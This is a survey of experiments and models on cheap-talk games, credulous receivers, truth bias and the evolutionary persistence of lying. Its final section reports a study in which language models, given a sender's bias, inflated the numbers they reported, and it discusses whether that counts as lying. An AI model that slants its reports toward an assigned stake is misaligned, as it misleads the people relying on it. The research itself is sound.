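Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, collected the data needed for this comparison. They paid students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, to play a game with five equally likely states: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender saw the state and sent one of these numbers, and the receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the state by the bias. Both players knew the bias. Roles changed at random, and no two players met twice.

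As the bias rose from 0.5 to 4, the correlation between the state and the receiver's choice fell from 0.88 to 0.21. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts a decline, but with a bias of 4 it also predicts babbling, so a receiver should choose 5 whatever she hears. These were the results of the 580 games with that bias:

| Message | Times sent | Average true state | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
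| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Senders chose the top message 57 percent of the time. Receivers discounted it heavily, but not quite enough. Over all messages, receivers' choices were 0.64 too high on average, about a sixth of the 4 that senders wanted. In equilibrium, receivers' errors would average zero.

The receivers also earned only 65.8 points per game, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Some of this loss came from erratic choices rather than trust.

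In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds with the bias fixed at 4, which allowed Cai and Wang to look for individual habits. As receivers, three players usually believed the message, three replied as if the sender had added his bias, 11 usually chose 5, nine came closest to the best reply to the senders they faced, and six fitted no type. Against those senders, a receiver who always believed the message would have earned 58 points per game, and one who always gave the best reply would have earned 77. Cai and Wang warn that the classification is not conclusive because several of the types behave very similarly.

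Receivers did not become less trusting with practice in this session. They earned 67.8 points per game in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, although they learned the true state after every round. However, each student was a receiver only about 15 times and saw only the results of her own games. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues in which receivers did become less gullible. Players in that experiment had 60 rounds and saw a summary of what other pairs had done.

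Cai and Wang also checked whether receivers were simply deferring to someone better informed. In a session with 48 students, they gave senders a signal that had a 10 percent chance of being a random number. Receivers still followed the messages far more than theory allows, so deference to experts does not seem to be the main cause.

### What senders look at

A sender's behaviour can also reveal how credulous he expects receivers to be. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) ran a similar game with 60 Caltech students, using states from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. Pairs played 45 rounds while a camera tracked some senders' gaze. With a bias of 2, babbling is again the only equilibrium, but the correlations between states, messages and choices were around 0.3.

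They estimated a reasoning level for each sender. About 18 percent told the truth (level 0), 25 percent were at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. Another 18 percent followed the equilibrium strategy, and 14 percent gave the best reply to actual receivers. Level-1 senders expect to be believed, so a quarter of the senders acted as if receivers were credulous, but this does not measure how many receivers were.

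The eye-tracking data support these estimates. The screen showed a table of payoffs for every state and action. Level-1 senders looked mostly at the payoffs they would get if the receiver chose the true state or the sender's preferred number, and level-2 senders also looked one step further. All of them had trouble seeing the game from the receiver's side. They looked at the row for the true state about five times as long as at any other row, although the receiver did not know which state was true.

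Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which might reflect guilt or mental effort. If guilt restrained senders, those who looked more at the receiver's payoffs should have lied less. But with a bias of 2, these senders lied more, with messages that differed from the truth by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for other senders.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment with 118 students in Taiwan and again found overcommunication, but their receivers do not look especially gullible. For most messages, receivers chose the action with the highest or second-highest payoff against the actual senders. After the top message, 5, they chose 3.4 on average, while the best reply with a bias of 2 was 4.

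Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4 is almost the same game on a different scale. On the converted scale, the UCLA students chose 3.8 in response to the top message, when the average state was 3.5. They trusted the message slightly too much, while the Taiwanese students were slightly too skeptical of it.

### Truth bias

Psychologists have also studied credulity by asking people to judge whether a speaker is lying. In a 2006 meta-analysis covering 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They correctly judged 61 percent of true statements to be true, but only 47 percent of lies to be false. This tendency to judge statements true is called truth bias.

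Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally accept what they hear without asking whether it is false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. Because most everyday statements are honest, people are usually right to accept them.

How well depends on how common lies are. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for a judge's accuracy, which with Bond and DePaulo's averages becomes

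accuracy = 61% × (share of true statements) + 47% × (share of lies).

If 5 percent of statements are lies, the average judge is right 60 percent of the time, while someone who believes everything is right 95 percent of the time. If 90 percent are lies, the judge's accuracy falls to 48 percent and the believer's to 10 percent. Many lie-detection studies use equal numbers of truths and lies, so a habit of trusting leads to more errors in these studies than it would among mostly honest people.

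A sender's motive to mislead, such as an analyst's bias, should make receivers suspicious. *Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005) tested whether it does. In its game, the sender is equally likely to be type A or type B and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which type he is. The receiver can then bet on A, bet on B or play safe. A correct bet earns her 4, a wrong bet 1, and playing safe 3. Type A wants her to know his type, but type B does better if she is unsure or takes him for A. Both players know these incentives. They are anonymous, and she cannot see his face or hear his voice. In every equilibrium, she plays safe.

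In the experiment, students in Japan played 156 games. Of the type-B senders, 69 percent claimed to be A, so only 54 percent of the claims to be A were true. A receiver who bet on such a claim could expect about 2.6, less than the 3 she could get by playing safe. Even so, 34 percent of receivers who heard "I am type A" bet on A, while 55 percent played safe and 11 percent bet on B. Play showed no sign of converging to the equilibrium over 13 rounds.

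People can believe others while lying themselves. Kawagoe and Takizawa had individual records for 13 players, each of whom played both sender and receiver. Four of them mostly hid their type as senders but, as receivers, took messages at face value at least some of the time.

### Do senders simply dislike lying?

Overcommunication might still come mainly from senders' reluctance to lie. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy, senders lied less when the lie cost the receiver more, which suggests that conscience matters. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to compare this explanation with one based on mistaken beliefs about the other player.

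The researchers recruited 240 students in Hong Kong, and 160 of them played in teams of two. Before each decision, teammates wrote to each other about what they expected the other side to do, what they recommended and why. The computer then carried out one member's choice at random, so each had a reason to give the other honest advice. The messages let the researchers see what players believed as well as what they did.

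The sender learned whether a colour was blue or green and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver could bet on blue, bet on green or play safe, earning 80 for a correct bet, 10 for a wrong one and 50 for playing safe. When the colour was blue, both players wanted the receiver to bet on blue. When it was green, the sender wanted the receiver to play safe, and preferred a wrong bet on blue to a correct bet on green. In equilibrium the receiver always plays safe and earns 50, but receivers averaged 57.6, which suggests overcommunication.

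Conscience explains little of this. When the colour was green, only 4 percent of senders said so, while 43 percent said "blue" and 53 percent said "either". Across both colours, 85 percent of messages were the most profitable given what the sender expected the receiver to do. Senders expressed a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6 percent of their notes, and mentioned payoffs in 95 percent. They told the truth roughly equally often whether or not they knew the round would count towards the receiver's pay.

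Some reluctance to lie carried over from a separate task, in which students were asked to report the lower of two dice and earned more for higher reports. Only 28 percent told the truth. As senders in the colour game, these students avoided false statements 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. The clearest difference was that they said "either" more often, so they seem to have cared more about avoiding outright lies than about being informative.

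Lafky and colleagues classify 59 percent of receivers' choices as naive, meaning that they were the best choices if the message was literally true. This figure overstates credulity, because 75 percent of the "blue" messages were true. Betting on blue after a "blue" message earned 62.5 on average, more than playing safe, so a strategic receiver would also have bet on blue.

The costly mistake was taking the message "either" literally. Senders used it almost only when the colour was green, so a bet on green would have earned about 74. But 49 percent of receivers who got this message played safe, as if it carried no information. A literal reader can lose money without being lied to, because she misses what the sender's choice of words reveals.

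The notes give a better measure of credulity. About 40 percent of receivers' choices were not the best reply to their own beliefs about the sender. Half of these choices followed the literal message, so in roughly one case in five, a receiver followed the message even though their beliefs favored a different choice.

### Trust built on small matters

In these games, each message stands alone, but Ettinger and Jehiel also tested their theory of the lie that follows four truths, with 417 subjects in Paris, mostly students. The subjects played the 20-message game described earlier, in which the fifth message counts most, with computers as the honest senders. In the main version, receivers knew that human senders lied half the time on average, but did not know what those senders stood to gain.

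About 28 percent of human senders told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth message, twice the share that the standard equilibrium predicts. These senders earned more over the first five messages than those who lied earlier, 361 points compared with 292.

After four true messages, a receiver was more likely to be facing one of these senders than an honest computer. She should have chosen a number roughly halfway between 0 and 1. Instead, receivers chose numbers that were on average within 0.29 of the message. Of those who had seen four truths, 57 percent grew steadily more trusting through the fifth message. Another 24 percent grew more trusting at first but became less trusting at the fifth. They earned 695 points over the five messages, compared with 615 for the group that kept growing more trusting.

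The same receivers were too suspicious of the less important messages, so credulity was only part of their mistake. As long as they had seen no lie, their decisions were further from those messages than the senders' behaviour justified. Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that the results fit a population in which three quarters of people reason coarsely. This share is different from α.

In another version, receivers knew the senders' payoffs. The tactic still earned much more than the alternatives the first two times people played, but it had no significant advantage from the third time on. Knowing the payoffs did not protect inexperienced receivers, but it seems to have helped them learn.

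### Small investors and large ones

Stock markets provide a test with real analysts and much higher stakes. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, especially when their bank helped issue the company's shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied whether investors allow for this bias. They used New York Stock Exchange trading records and treated large trades as those of institutions and small trades as those of individuals.

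| | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| After a "buy" recommendation | No unusual trading | Buy |
| After a "hold" recommendation | Sell | No unusual trading |
| When the analyst's bank helped issue the shares | Discount good ratings more | Make no distinction |

Large traders treat each rating as roughly one step worse than its wording. Small traders follow the ratings literally, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar find that the stocks these traders buy as a result earn less than expected for their risk. In the published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), large traders do buy after a "strong buy", which fits a discount of about one step.

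The pattern resembles the mixed audience in Kartik and colleagues' model. The third row is the strongest evidence of credulity. A small trader might follow recommendations because she has no better source, but that would not explain why she trusts a bank's own analyst as much as an independent one. She may not know that the analyst works for the bank, or may not think it matters.

Evidence from investors also suggests that people are credulous. *Analyze this* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2006) describes a study of more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts between 1993 and 1999. Both large and small investors reacted to the reports, but large investors made more money by doing so, and small investors seemed less aware of the analysts' conflicts of interest.

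### Listeners who adjust

In some experiments, receivers interpret a message differently when the situation changes. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, describes one in which a sender promises a receiver some share of $10. If the receiver agrees to play, the sender divides the money however he likes. If she refuses, each gets $2. In a second version, two senders make promises and the receiver chooses between them.

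Competition between two senders raised the average offer in the first laboratory round from $4.80 to $5.60, but receivers did not expect significantly more money and senders did not hand over significantly more. With a single sender, an offer of $6 was a bad sign, since more than half of the senders who made one planned to give nothing. With two senders, fewer than a fifth of those who offered $6 planned to give nothing, and an offer of $6 led to about the same payment as an offer of $5. Receivers found only the $5 offer persuasive when there was one sender, but found both offers persuasive when there were two.

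These receivers got no feedback between rounds, so they could not have learned the new meaning from experience. They seem to have understood that a competing sender has to promise a little more. A credulous receiver, or one who always subtracts the same amount, would have expected the payment to rise with the offer.

Average credulity also seems to disappear when the sender's and receiver's interests are wholly opposed. In a second game, Lafky and colleagues had senders announce which of two actions they would take. Both players then chose simultaneously, and the sender won if the choices matched, while the receiver won if they differed. Receivers earned 30.6 on average, almost exactly the 30 that theory predicts. Their choices were consistent with believing the announcement about 47 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

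Distrust can even be strong enough for senders to exploit. Lafky and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter in which a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected receivers to disbelieve it, as Kongming did with his fires.

### How large is the credulous share?

None of these experiments measured α directly, but some allow a rough estimate of it for single encounters in which the receiver knows the sender's motive.

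| Experiment | Basis of the estimate | Credulous share |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wang | Players who usually believed the message | 9% |
| Cai and Wang | Share of believers that would make average choices 0.64 too high | 29% |
| Lafky and colleagues | Choices that followed the words against the receiver's own beliefs | 20% |
| Kawagoe and Takizawa | Bets on A after a claim to be A, minus bets on B | 23% |

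For the second row, we assume that receivers who don't believe the messages draw the correct inference. Messages in that game exceeded the true state by 2.23 on average, so 29 percent of receivers would have to believe them to produce the error of 0.64. In the last row, we subtract the bets on B because careless players probably bet on A about as often as on B.

A range of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore reasonable for this setting. On a scale without limits, senders would then overstate by between three and ten times their bias. These experiments cannot test that prediction because all their scales have a maximum, but senders do crowd onto the highest message, as the model with a ceiling predicts.

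The range will not apply in every setting. The subjects were students who had just read the rules, including what the sender stood to gain. A small investor has to discover the analyst's motive for herself, so α could well be higher among the public. We cannot estimate how much higher from the trading data, because they show how small traders react as a group, not how many are credulous. Where honesty is common, taking messages literally may be the best policy even for a strategic receiver, which makes strategic and credulous receivers hard to tell apart.

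The model also leaves out an important group, receivers who ignore what they hear. About a third of Cai and Wang's receivers did this, although they could have earned more by using the information. Such people lower the average response, so a market can look sceptical overall even though some of its members believe everything they hear.

Finally, inflation depends on how credulous senders think receivers are, and senders can be wrong. In the game of opposed interests, senders expected receivers to believe them in 64 percent of cases, but receivers acted as if they believed them in only 47 percent.

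## Whether credulity survives learning and selection

Kartik and colleagues hold the credulous share α fixed. The main objection to such models is that people who keep losing money should learn or leave the market, so α should fall towards zero. But being strategic also has drawbacks, and the analyst changes his reports when his audience changes.

### What has to be stable

Biologists' standard test of whether a habit can last is evolutionary stability. John Maynard Smith defined the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, and a paper he published with Price the next year made it widely known, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if a small group using any other strategy, t, does worse in a population that uses s. If u(s, t) is the payoff from playing s against t, this requires either u(s, s) > u(t, s), or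 both u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t). Neutral stability is weaker and requires only that the small group do no better.

The analyst's reports depend on the mix of credulous and strategic investors, although investors do not play against each other. A mix of investors is stable if whichever group grows slightly then does worse than the other. This holds whether successful habits spread through learning, imitation or inheritance.

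Lying and credulity can each persist without the other. When lying is costly and every employer is strategic, referees still exaggerate even though no employer takes them literally. Gullible people can also survive because nobody tries to fool them. Kartik and colleagues' deceived investors remain only if both lying and credulity persist.

### A tipping point

The following calculation is an illustration based on Kartik and colleagues' formula, not a result from their paper. Suppose it costs c to be strategic, in the same units as the investor's loss. This covers the work of finding out the analyst's bias and estimating how many other readers are credulous. A credulous investor avoids this cost, but her estimate is too high by b/α, so she loses b²/α². The two types do equally well when b²/α² = c, which gives

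α = b/√c.

With b = 1 and c = 4, this share is one half. A strategic investor always pays 4, while a credulous investor's loss depends on α:

| Credulous share α | Overstatement | Credulous investor's loss | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Credulity |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.78 | Credulity |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | Scepticism |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | Scepticism |

One half is a tipping point. If α rises slightly above it, the analyst exaggerates less, so credulity becomes the cheaper habit and spreads further. If α falls slightly below it, he exaggerates more and drives more investors to scepticism. If habits spread in proportion to how much better they do, the share changes at the rate

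dα/dt = α(1 − α)(c − b²/α²).

An all-credulous audience is stable when c exceeds b². In the example, each credulous investor loses 1, and becoming strategic would avoid that loss but incur one of 4. An all-strategic audience is also stable, because a few credulous entrants would face enormous overstatements. When c is below b², the strategic share grows from any mixed starting point.

The objection therefore holds for audiences with few credulous members but can fail for audiences with many. Investors are also worse off at the sceptical end, where each pays 4, than at the credulous end, where each loses 1.

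A course that taught investors to be sceptical would wear off if it cut α only from 0.8 to 0.6, because its graduates would find that discounting cost them more than it saved. If a course cut α from 0.6 to 0.4, scepticism would keep spreading after it ended, as growing exaggeration pushed the remaining credulous investors to learn, with the largest losses falling on those who learned last.

The example assumes that scepticism costs everyone the same. Suppose instead that three investors in ten are professionals who can discount reports for free, while doing so would cost the others 4. If only the professionals are strategic, α is 0.7 and each credulous investor loses 2.04, which is less than 4, so she stays credulous. This mix is stable and resembles the large and small traders in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data. If six in ten were professionals, the others would lose 6.25 by being credulous,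 so they would become strategic too.

### How a ceiling changes the calculation

On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, with a bias of 0.5, the ceiling barely changes the tipping point. When α is 0.3, a credulous investor loses about 2.4 more than a strategic one, before counting the cost of scepticism. If scepticism costs 2.4, the tipping point is therefore 0.3, compared with 0.32 in the formula without a ceiling.

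The scale's ceiling of 10 matters more when credulous investors are rare. Without it, their average loss would grow without limit as their share, α, approached zero. Because no company can get more than a 10, that loss cannot exceed about 33. Strategic investors lose about 1.6 when α is close to zero. If scepticism lowered an investor's payoff by more than about 32, a credulous investor would therefore do better even in an almost wholly strategic audience, and that audience would no longer be stable.

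Few people would pay so much, because an investor can ignore the ratings for free and always estimate 5, which loses her 8.3 on average. But investors who do this give the analyst no reason to exaggerate, since his ratings don't affect their estimates. If all the other investors were credulous, he would overstate by 0.5 and they would lose 0.24. Credulity therefore does better than ignoring the ratings unless there are enough strategic investors to push up the overstatement.

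### When strategic receivers protect the credulous

Crawford suggested that strategic and simpler players could coexist in his game of feints, because all receivers do equally well when strategic players are common on both sides. However, that result gives no reason for the share of each type to stay constant.

With 80 percent of senders strategic and 10 percent of receivers inverters, as before, a small penalty for being strategic should make the share of believers settle near 42 percent. Below that share, believers do slightly better than strategic receivers. Above it, so many receivers defend Normandy when they hear "Normandy" that strategic senders begin to exploit them. A believer's loss then jumps from 0.58 to 1.20, while a strategic receiver loses only 0.14 plus the penalty.

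In the analyst's market, by contrast, each investor who becomes sceptical gives the remaining credulous investors more reason to do the same, so the market does not settle at a mix of credulous and sceptical investors in this way.

The calculation holds the senders' habits fixed, but *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) lets both senders and receivers change theirs. The sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and the receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if she is right about the toss; otherwise the sender wins. Players sometimes compare results with someone in the same role and copy a more successful habit.

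In a very large population, lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe, and belief declines when more than half of senders lie. The shares of lying senders and believing receivers circle around one half and never settle. If both shares start at 60 percent and the two roles have equal stakes, each share swings between 36 and 64 percent.

In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one habit in each role. Players in the role with more at stake copy success faster and usually lose, because they tend to settle on one habit first and the other side then adapts to it. All receivers may end up believing liars, but this lasts only because the model has no way for an extinct habit to return. Vieira and Fontanari's stability analysis shows that a few disbelievers could invade such a population.

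### Why better reasoners do not always take over

Similar questions arise about people who reason only a step or two ahead. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) models a large population whose members meet at random to play unfamiliar games. Each person has a fixed level of reasoning, and levels with higher payoffs become more common. The model assumes no penalty for extra reasoning.

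The outcome depends on the game. If two people only need to coordinate, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice and earns the same. In other games, a less common choice can earn more. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, two players compete for a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 6. If both players fight, each gets −1 on average. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes the whole prize. If both yield, they share it.

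Level-0 players in this model choose at random. A level-1 player expects to face level-0 players and fights, because fighting earns 1.5 on average and yielding earns 1. A level-2 player yields when expecting a fight. When two thirds of the population fight, both choices earn the same, so level-1 and level-2 players can coexist even though one group thinks further ahead.

In other games, each player gains by staying one step ahead. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people name amounts of money, and the one who names the lower amount gets a bonus at the other's expense. Only the highest levels of reasoning survive in this kind of game, unless more advanced players can recognize lower-level ones, in which case the lower levels may survive too. Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, finds that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions, and extends the result to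 players who learn from the average of past play.

These results do not directly explain credulity, because level-0 players here act at random instead of believing what they read. The analyst's game is also closer to the Traveller's Dilemma, since analysts want to be one step ahead of investors and investors want to catch up. If reasoning took no effort, neither side would have a reason to stop reasoning further ahead.

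The effort of reasoning can stop analysts and investors from escalating. Suppose the bias is 1, each step of reasoning lowers an investor's payoff by 2, and analysts reason without effort. When analysts add 4, an investor who subtracts 3 loses 1 from her error and 6 from reasoning, a total of 7. If she subtracted 2 or 4, she would lose 8. Analysts have no reason to change either, because her estimate is too high by exactly 1, which matches their bias. The same holds when analysts add 1 and investors subtract nothing, so inflation could settle at different levels. This argument works best for first encounters, because an investor who has learned to subtract 3 no longer has to work it out.

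### Tricksters and suckers

In these examples, only receivers pay for skill. Conlisk (2001), in *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence*, considers a population whose members prey on one another and can become more skilled at a cost. He shows that "tricksters" and "suckers" might coexist in the long run, and that making one level of skill more expensive does not change the share of people at that level.

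In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) give an example in which people play Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A more skilled player always deceives a less skilled one into playing Rock, and then plays Paper. Equally skilled players choose at random and break even on average.

Suppose level 1 is free, level 2 costs 0.6, level 3 costs 1.3, and any higher level costs more than 2. People at all three levels earn the same when 30 percent are at level 1, 30 percent at level 2 and 40 percent at level 3. If the cost of level 3 rises to 1.4, the shares become 20, 40 and 40 percent. The share of the best deceivers, those at level 3, stays the same because it depends on the comparison between levels 1 and 2, which does not involve the cost of level 3.

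In the first case, everyone loses 0.7 on average once we count the cost of skill. If everyone were a sucker, they would all break even. But one person who acquired level 2 would win every game and gain 0.4 net of its cost, so a population of suckers is not stable.

Heller and Mohlin's main result concerns a broader class of games. Players differ in their preferences as well as their skill, and a more skilled player has some chance of deceiving a less skilled one about what she herself wants and intends to do. When deception fails, both players see each other's preferences and respond to them. The result covers games that have no ties between payoffs and in which a player can punish another by holding her below the best average payoff the two could share.

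In such games, a population can be stable only if everyone has the lowest level of skill and each pair plays efficiently, meaning that it earns the largest possible total. The gain from exploiting a victim must also be no larger than the effective cost of deception, which is the lowest ratio of a skill level's cost to its chance of success.

For example, suppose two people earn 3 each by cooperating, and a deceiver earns 5 by cheating a cooperator, a gain of 2. If the skill needed to deceive costs 1.5 and works half the time, its effective cost is 3. A deceiver then averages 2.5, less than the 3 she would earn by cooperating, so gullible people survive and nobody deceives them. If the skill works 90 percent of the time, a deceiver averages 3.3 and can invade the population. No stable population then exists, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that societies would cycle between naive cooperation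 and periods when people with different levels of skill coexist.

The gullible are protected in this example only if people who are not deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. Even a small chance of missing them makes cooperation unstable. The model also treats deceiving others and resisting deception as one skill. But an investor who learns to see through analysts does not gain a way to cheat anyone, so she has less reason to develop that skill than a trickster has.

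### Mostly honest surroundings

Credulity does less harm when most messages are true. Suppose one report in 20 comes from a biased analyst, but an investor must incur the cost of scepticism on every report to find out which one. The tipping point becomes b√(0.05/c). With b = 1 and c = 4, it falls from 0.50 to 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that the experiments suggest. This fits Levine's view that people are usually right to accept what they hear.

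Disbelief also helps less when it does not reveal the truth. In *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019), a sender reports the roll of a die. A receiver who doubts the report has to guess among the other five numbers, so when the sender lies, she is right only a fifth of the time. She is more likely to get the number right by believing the report, unless more than five reports in six are false. In the version where lies hurt both sides, all senders end up honest and all receivers believe them.

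Animals can face the same problem. Vieira and Fontanari mention the viceroy butterfly, whose resemblance to the poisonous monarch discourages blue jays from eating it. Suppose a jay gains 1 from eating an edible butterfly and loses 9 from eating a poisonous one. It should avoid all butterflies with this pattern unless more than 90 percent are edible mimics. Above that share, jays do better to attack, and the mimics lose their protection. Mimicry can therefore last while honest signals are common enough and ignoring one does enough harm. Avoiding the pattern is then the jay's best response to the actual mix of butterflies, so the jay is not credulous in the sense used for investors.

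### Missing feedback and new arrivals

People can learn from a mistake only if they find out about it. Mohlin notes that some of the most important decisions, such as choosing a career or a partner, offer little chance to learn by repetition. Even frequent feedback may be too coarse to reveal a mistake. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers can know the overall rate of lying and still trust the message most likely to be false.

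In other settings, individuals learn but the audience does not, because new people keep arriving. Suppose a tenth of investors leave each year and credulous newcomers replace them. If three in ten of the credulous investors who stay learn to discount, α settles at 0.27:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.27 = 0.27.

The analyst then overstates by 3.7 times his bias. If all investors learned within a year, α would still be 0.10, and he would overstate by ten times his bias. Faster learning shortens the time each investor is credulous, but it exposes newcomers to larger lies. This case differs from the tipping-point example because newcomers have not compared the two habits, so they keep α above zero even when credulity is a poor choice.

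### Lies that last although everyone is rational

False beliefs can also persist without credulous receivers. In Cheng and Hsiaw's *Bayesian Doublespeak* (2022), receivers see an endless series of messages about a fact that is either 0 or 1. They update their beliefs correctly but do not know whether the sender is honest. The sender sees only a series of signals about the fact, each right 75 percent of the time.

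Suppose an honest sender reports every signal accurately and a malevolent one reverses every signal. If 75 percent of the messages are 1, either the fact is 1 and the sender is honest, or the fact is 0 and the sender is malevolent. The receiver cannot tell these two cases apart by collecting more messages. If she initially thought the sender 80 percent likely to be honest, and 0 and 1 equally likely, she will end up 80 percent sure that the fact is 1. If the sender is malevolent, the receiver will be wrong however many messages she gets.

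Receivers with different initial beliefs can also disagree forever. A receiver who trusted the sender equally but initially gave the fact only a 10 percent chance of being 1 would end up at 31 percent after the same messages.

Cheng and Hsiaw call such misleading messages doublespeak, because an honest sender could have produced the same pattern. A sender who always wants people to believe 1 can ignore her signals, rather than reverse them, and say "1" 75 percent of the time, as an honest sender would if the fact were 1. One of Cheng and Hsiaw's examples is a doctor who recommends a drug because its manufacturer pays him.

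When receivers can pay to check the fact before acting, some learn more, but senders do not become more truthful because too few receivers check. Concern for reputation can make more senders honest, because they then care what receivers think of them as well as what receivers do.

Doublespeak requires that receivers do not learn the truth along the way. It is a poor explanation for errors about company profits, because a firm's results eventually show whether the forecasts were right. It better explains errors about questions such as whether an election was fair, where people may never see evidence they accept without relying on the officials who report it.

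### How to tell the explanations apart

Rational receivers who start with correct beliefs about senders should make errors that average zero, while credulous ones should err in the direction that biased senders want. Changes in what receivers know give further tests:

| Why the lies last | Average error across all senders | If receivers learn the sender's motive for free | If they see past claims beside the outcomes |
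|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers follow a fixed habit | In the sender's favour | No change | No change |
| Scepticism costs too much | In the sender's favour | Error falls | Error falls if the record makes discounting easier |
| New receivers keep arriving | In the sender's favour, mostly among newcomers | Error falls if newcomers understand the motive | Newcomers learn sooner |
| Doublespeak | Zero | Receivers can interpret the messages correctly | Receivers can identify the sender's type |
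| Lying is costly, but all receivers are strategic | Zero | No change | No change |

In laboratory experiments, receivers became harder to fool with practice when they knew the senders' payoffs or saw a summary of other pairs' results, which is evidence against credulity being a completely fixed habit.

Small stock traders, who trusted a bank's own analysts as much as independent ones, are harder to classify. Doublespeak probably isn't the reason, since they could eventually compare the ratings with the stocks' returns. Looking up the bank's interest may have taken too much effort, or many of the traders may have been new to the market. Tracking the same traders for several years would help separate these explanations. Traders should make the mistake less often as they gain experience if being new to the market caused it, but if the effort of checking was the cause, even experienced traders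 should keep making it until someone prints the bank's interest next to the rating.

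## How AI systems word their claims when they have a stake

Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose cheap-talk solutions appear in the first section, put eight language models (the programs behind AI chatbots) in the analyst's position. Each prompt gave a state between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, explained what the sender wanted, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers collected 39,569 messages. In place of a receiver, they used a statistical program that learned what each model's messages usually meant and estimated the state from them.

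### Adding the bias once

Cheap-talk theory predicts messages that only place the state in an interval. The models usually sent a precise number instead, equal to the state plus their bias. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would send 0.52 when the state was 0.40. When the bias was zero, they reported the state itself. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, the messages of the first four models scored between 0.78 and 0.94, while the most informative equilibria score between 0.18 and 0.53.

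Whether adding the bias pays depends on the receiver. These are the sender's losses with a bias of 0.12, away from the ends of the scale:

| Receiver | Sender reports x | Sender reports x + 0.12 | Sender reports x + 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the number | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Always subtracts 0.12 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Learns the sender's habit and corrects for it | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

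If the receiver is certain to be credulous, the sender does best by adding its bias once. This is the overstatement b/α with α = 1, and it is also what a level-1 sender does. The sender gains nothing this way against a receiver who has learned to subtract 0.12 from its reports, because she acts on the true state and the sender loses as much as if it had been honest from the start.

A sender who expected a mixed audience would exaggerate more. The laboratory experiments with people suggested that the share of credulous receivers is between 0.1 and 0.3. With a bias of 0.04, the sender would then exaggerate by between 0.13 and 0.40, before accounting for the cap at the top of the scale.

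### A false claim or a request?

The number may not be a lie, because the prompts never instruct the model to report the state in its message. One version explicitly describes the sender as wanting the receiver to choose an action close to x + b. A bare "0.52" could therefore mean "the state is 0.52", which is false, or "please choose 0.52", which openly names the action that the payoff rule favours.

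The researchers asked the four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to state the receiver's ideal action and their own. The models gave both correctly in 41 of 45 cases, so they were not simply confusing the two numbers.

We can't use the effect of framing to choose between the two readings. Some prompts stressed honesty and others told the model to maximize its own payoff, with a negligible difference in how much the messages revealed. If the models had meant their numbers as claims about the state, we might expect the honesty prompt to make them stop exaggerating. But this measure would not detect that change, because x + 0.12 reveals exactly as much as x.

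Changing the scale would give a better test. Suppose the receiver's best action is twice the state, and the sender wants an action 0.12 higher. When the state is 0.30, a sender who expects the receiver to believe a claim about the state should report 0.36, which leads her to choose 0.72. A sender that names its preferred action would write 0.72. The researchers could instead tell the model that the receiver always subtracts 0.12 from the report. A strategic sender would add 0.24, while one that names its preferred action would still add 0.12. Without such a test, the experiment shows that an assigned bias shifts the models' numbers, but not that the models lie.

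### Hints about the equilibrium

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named the correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning never named the correct interval.

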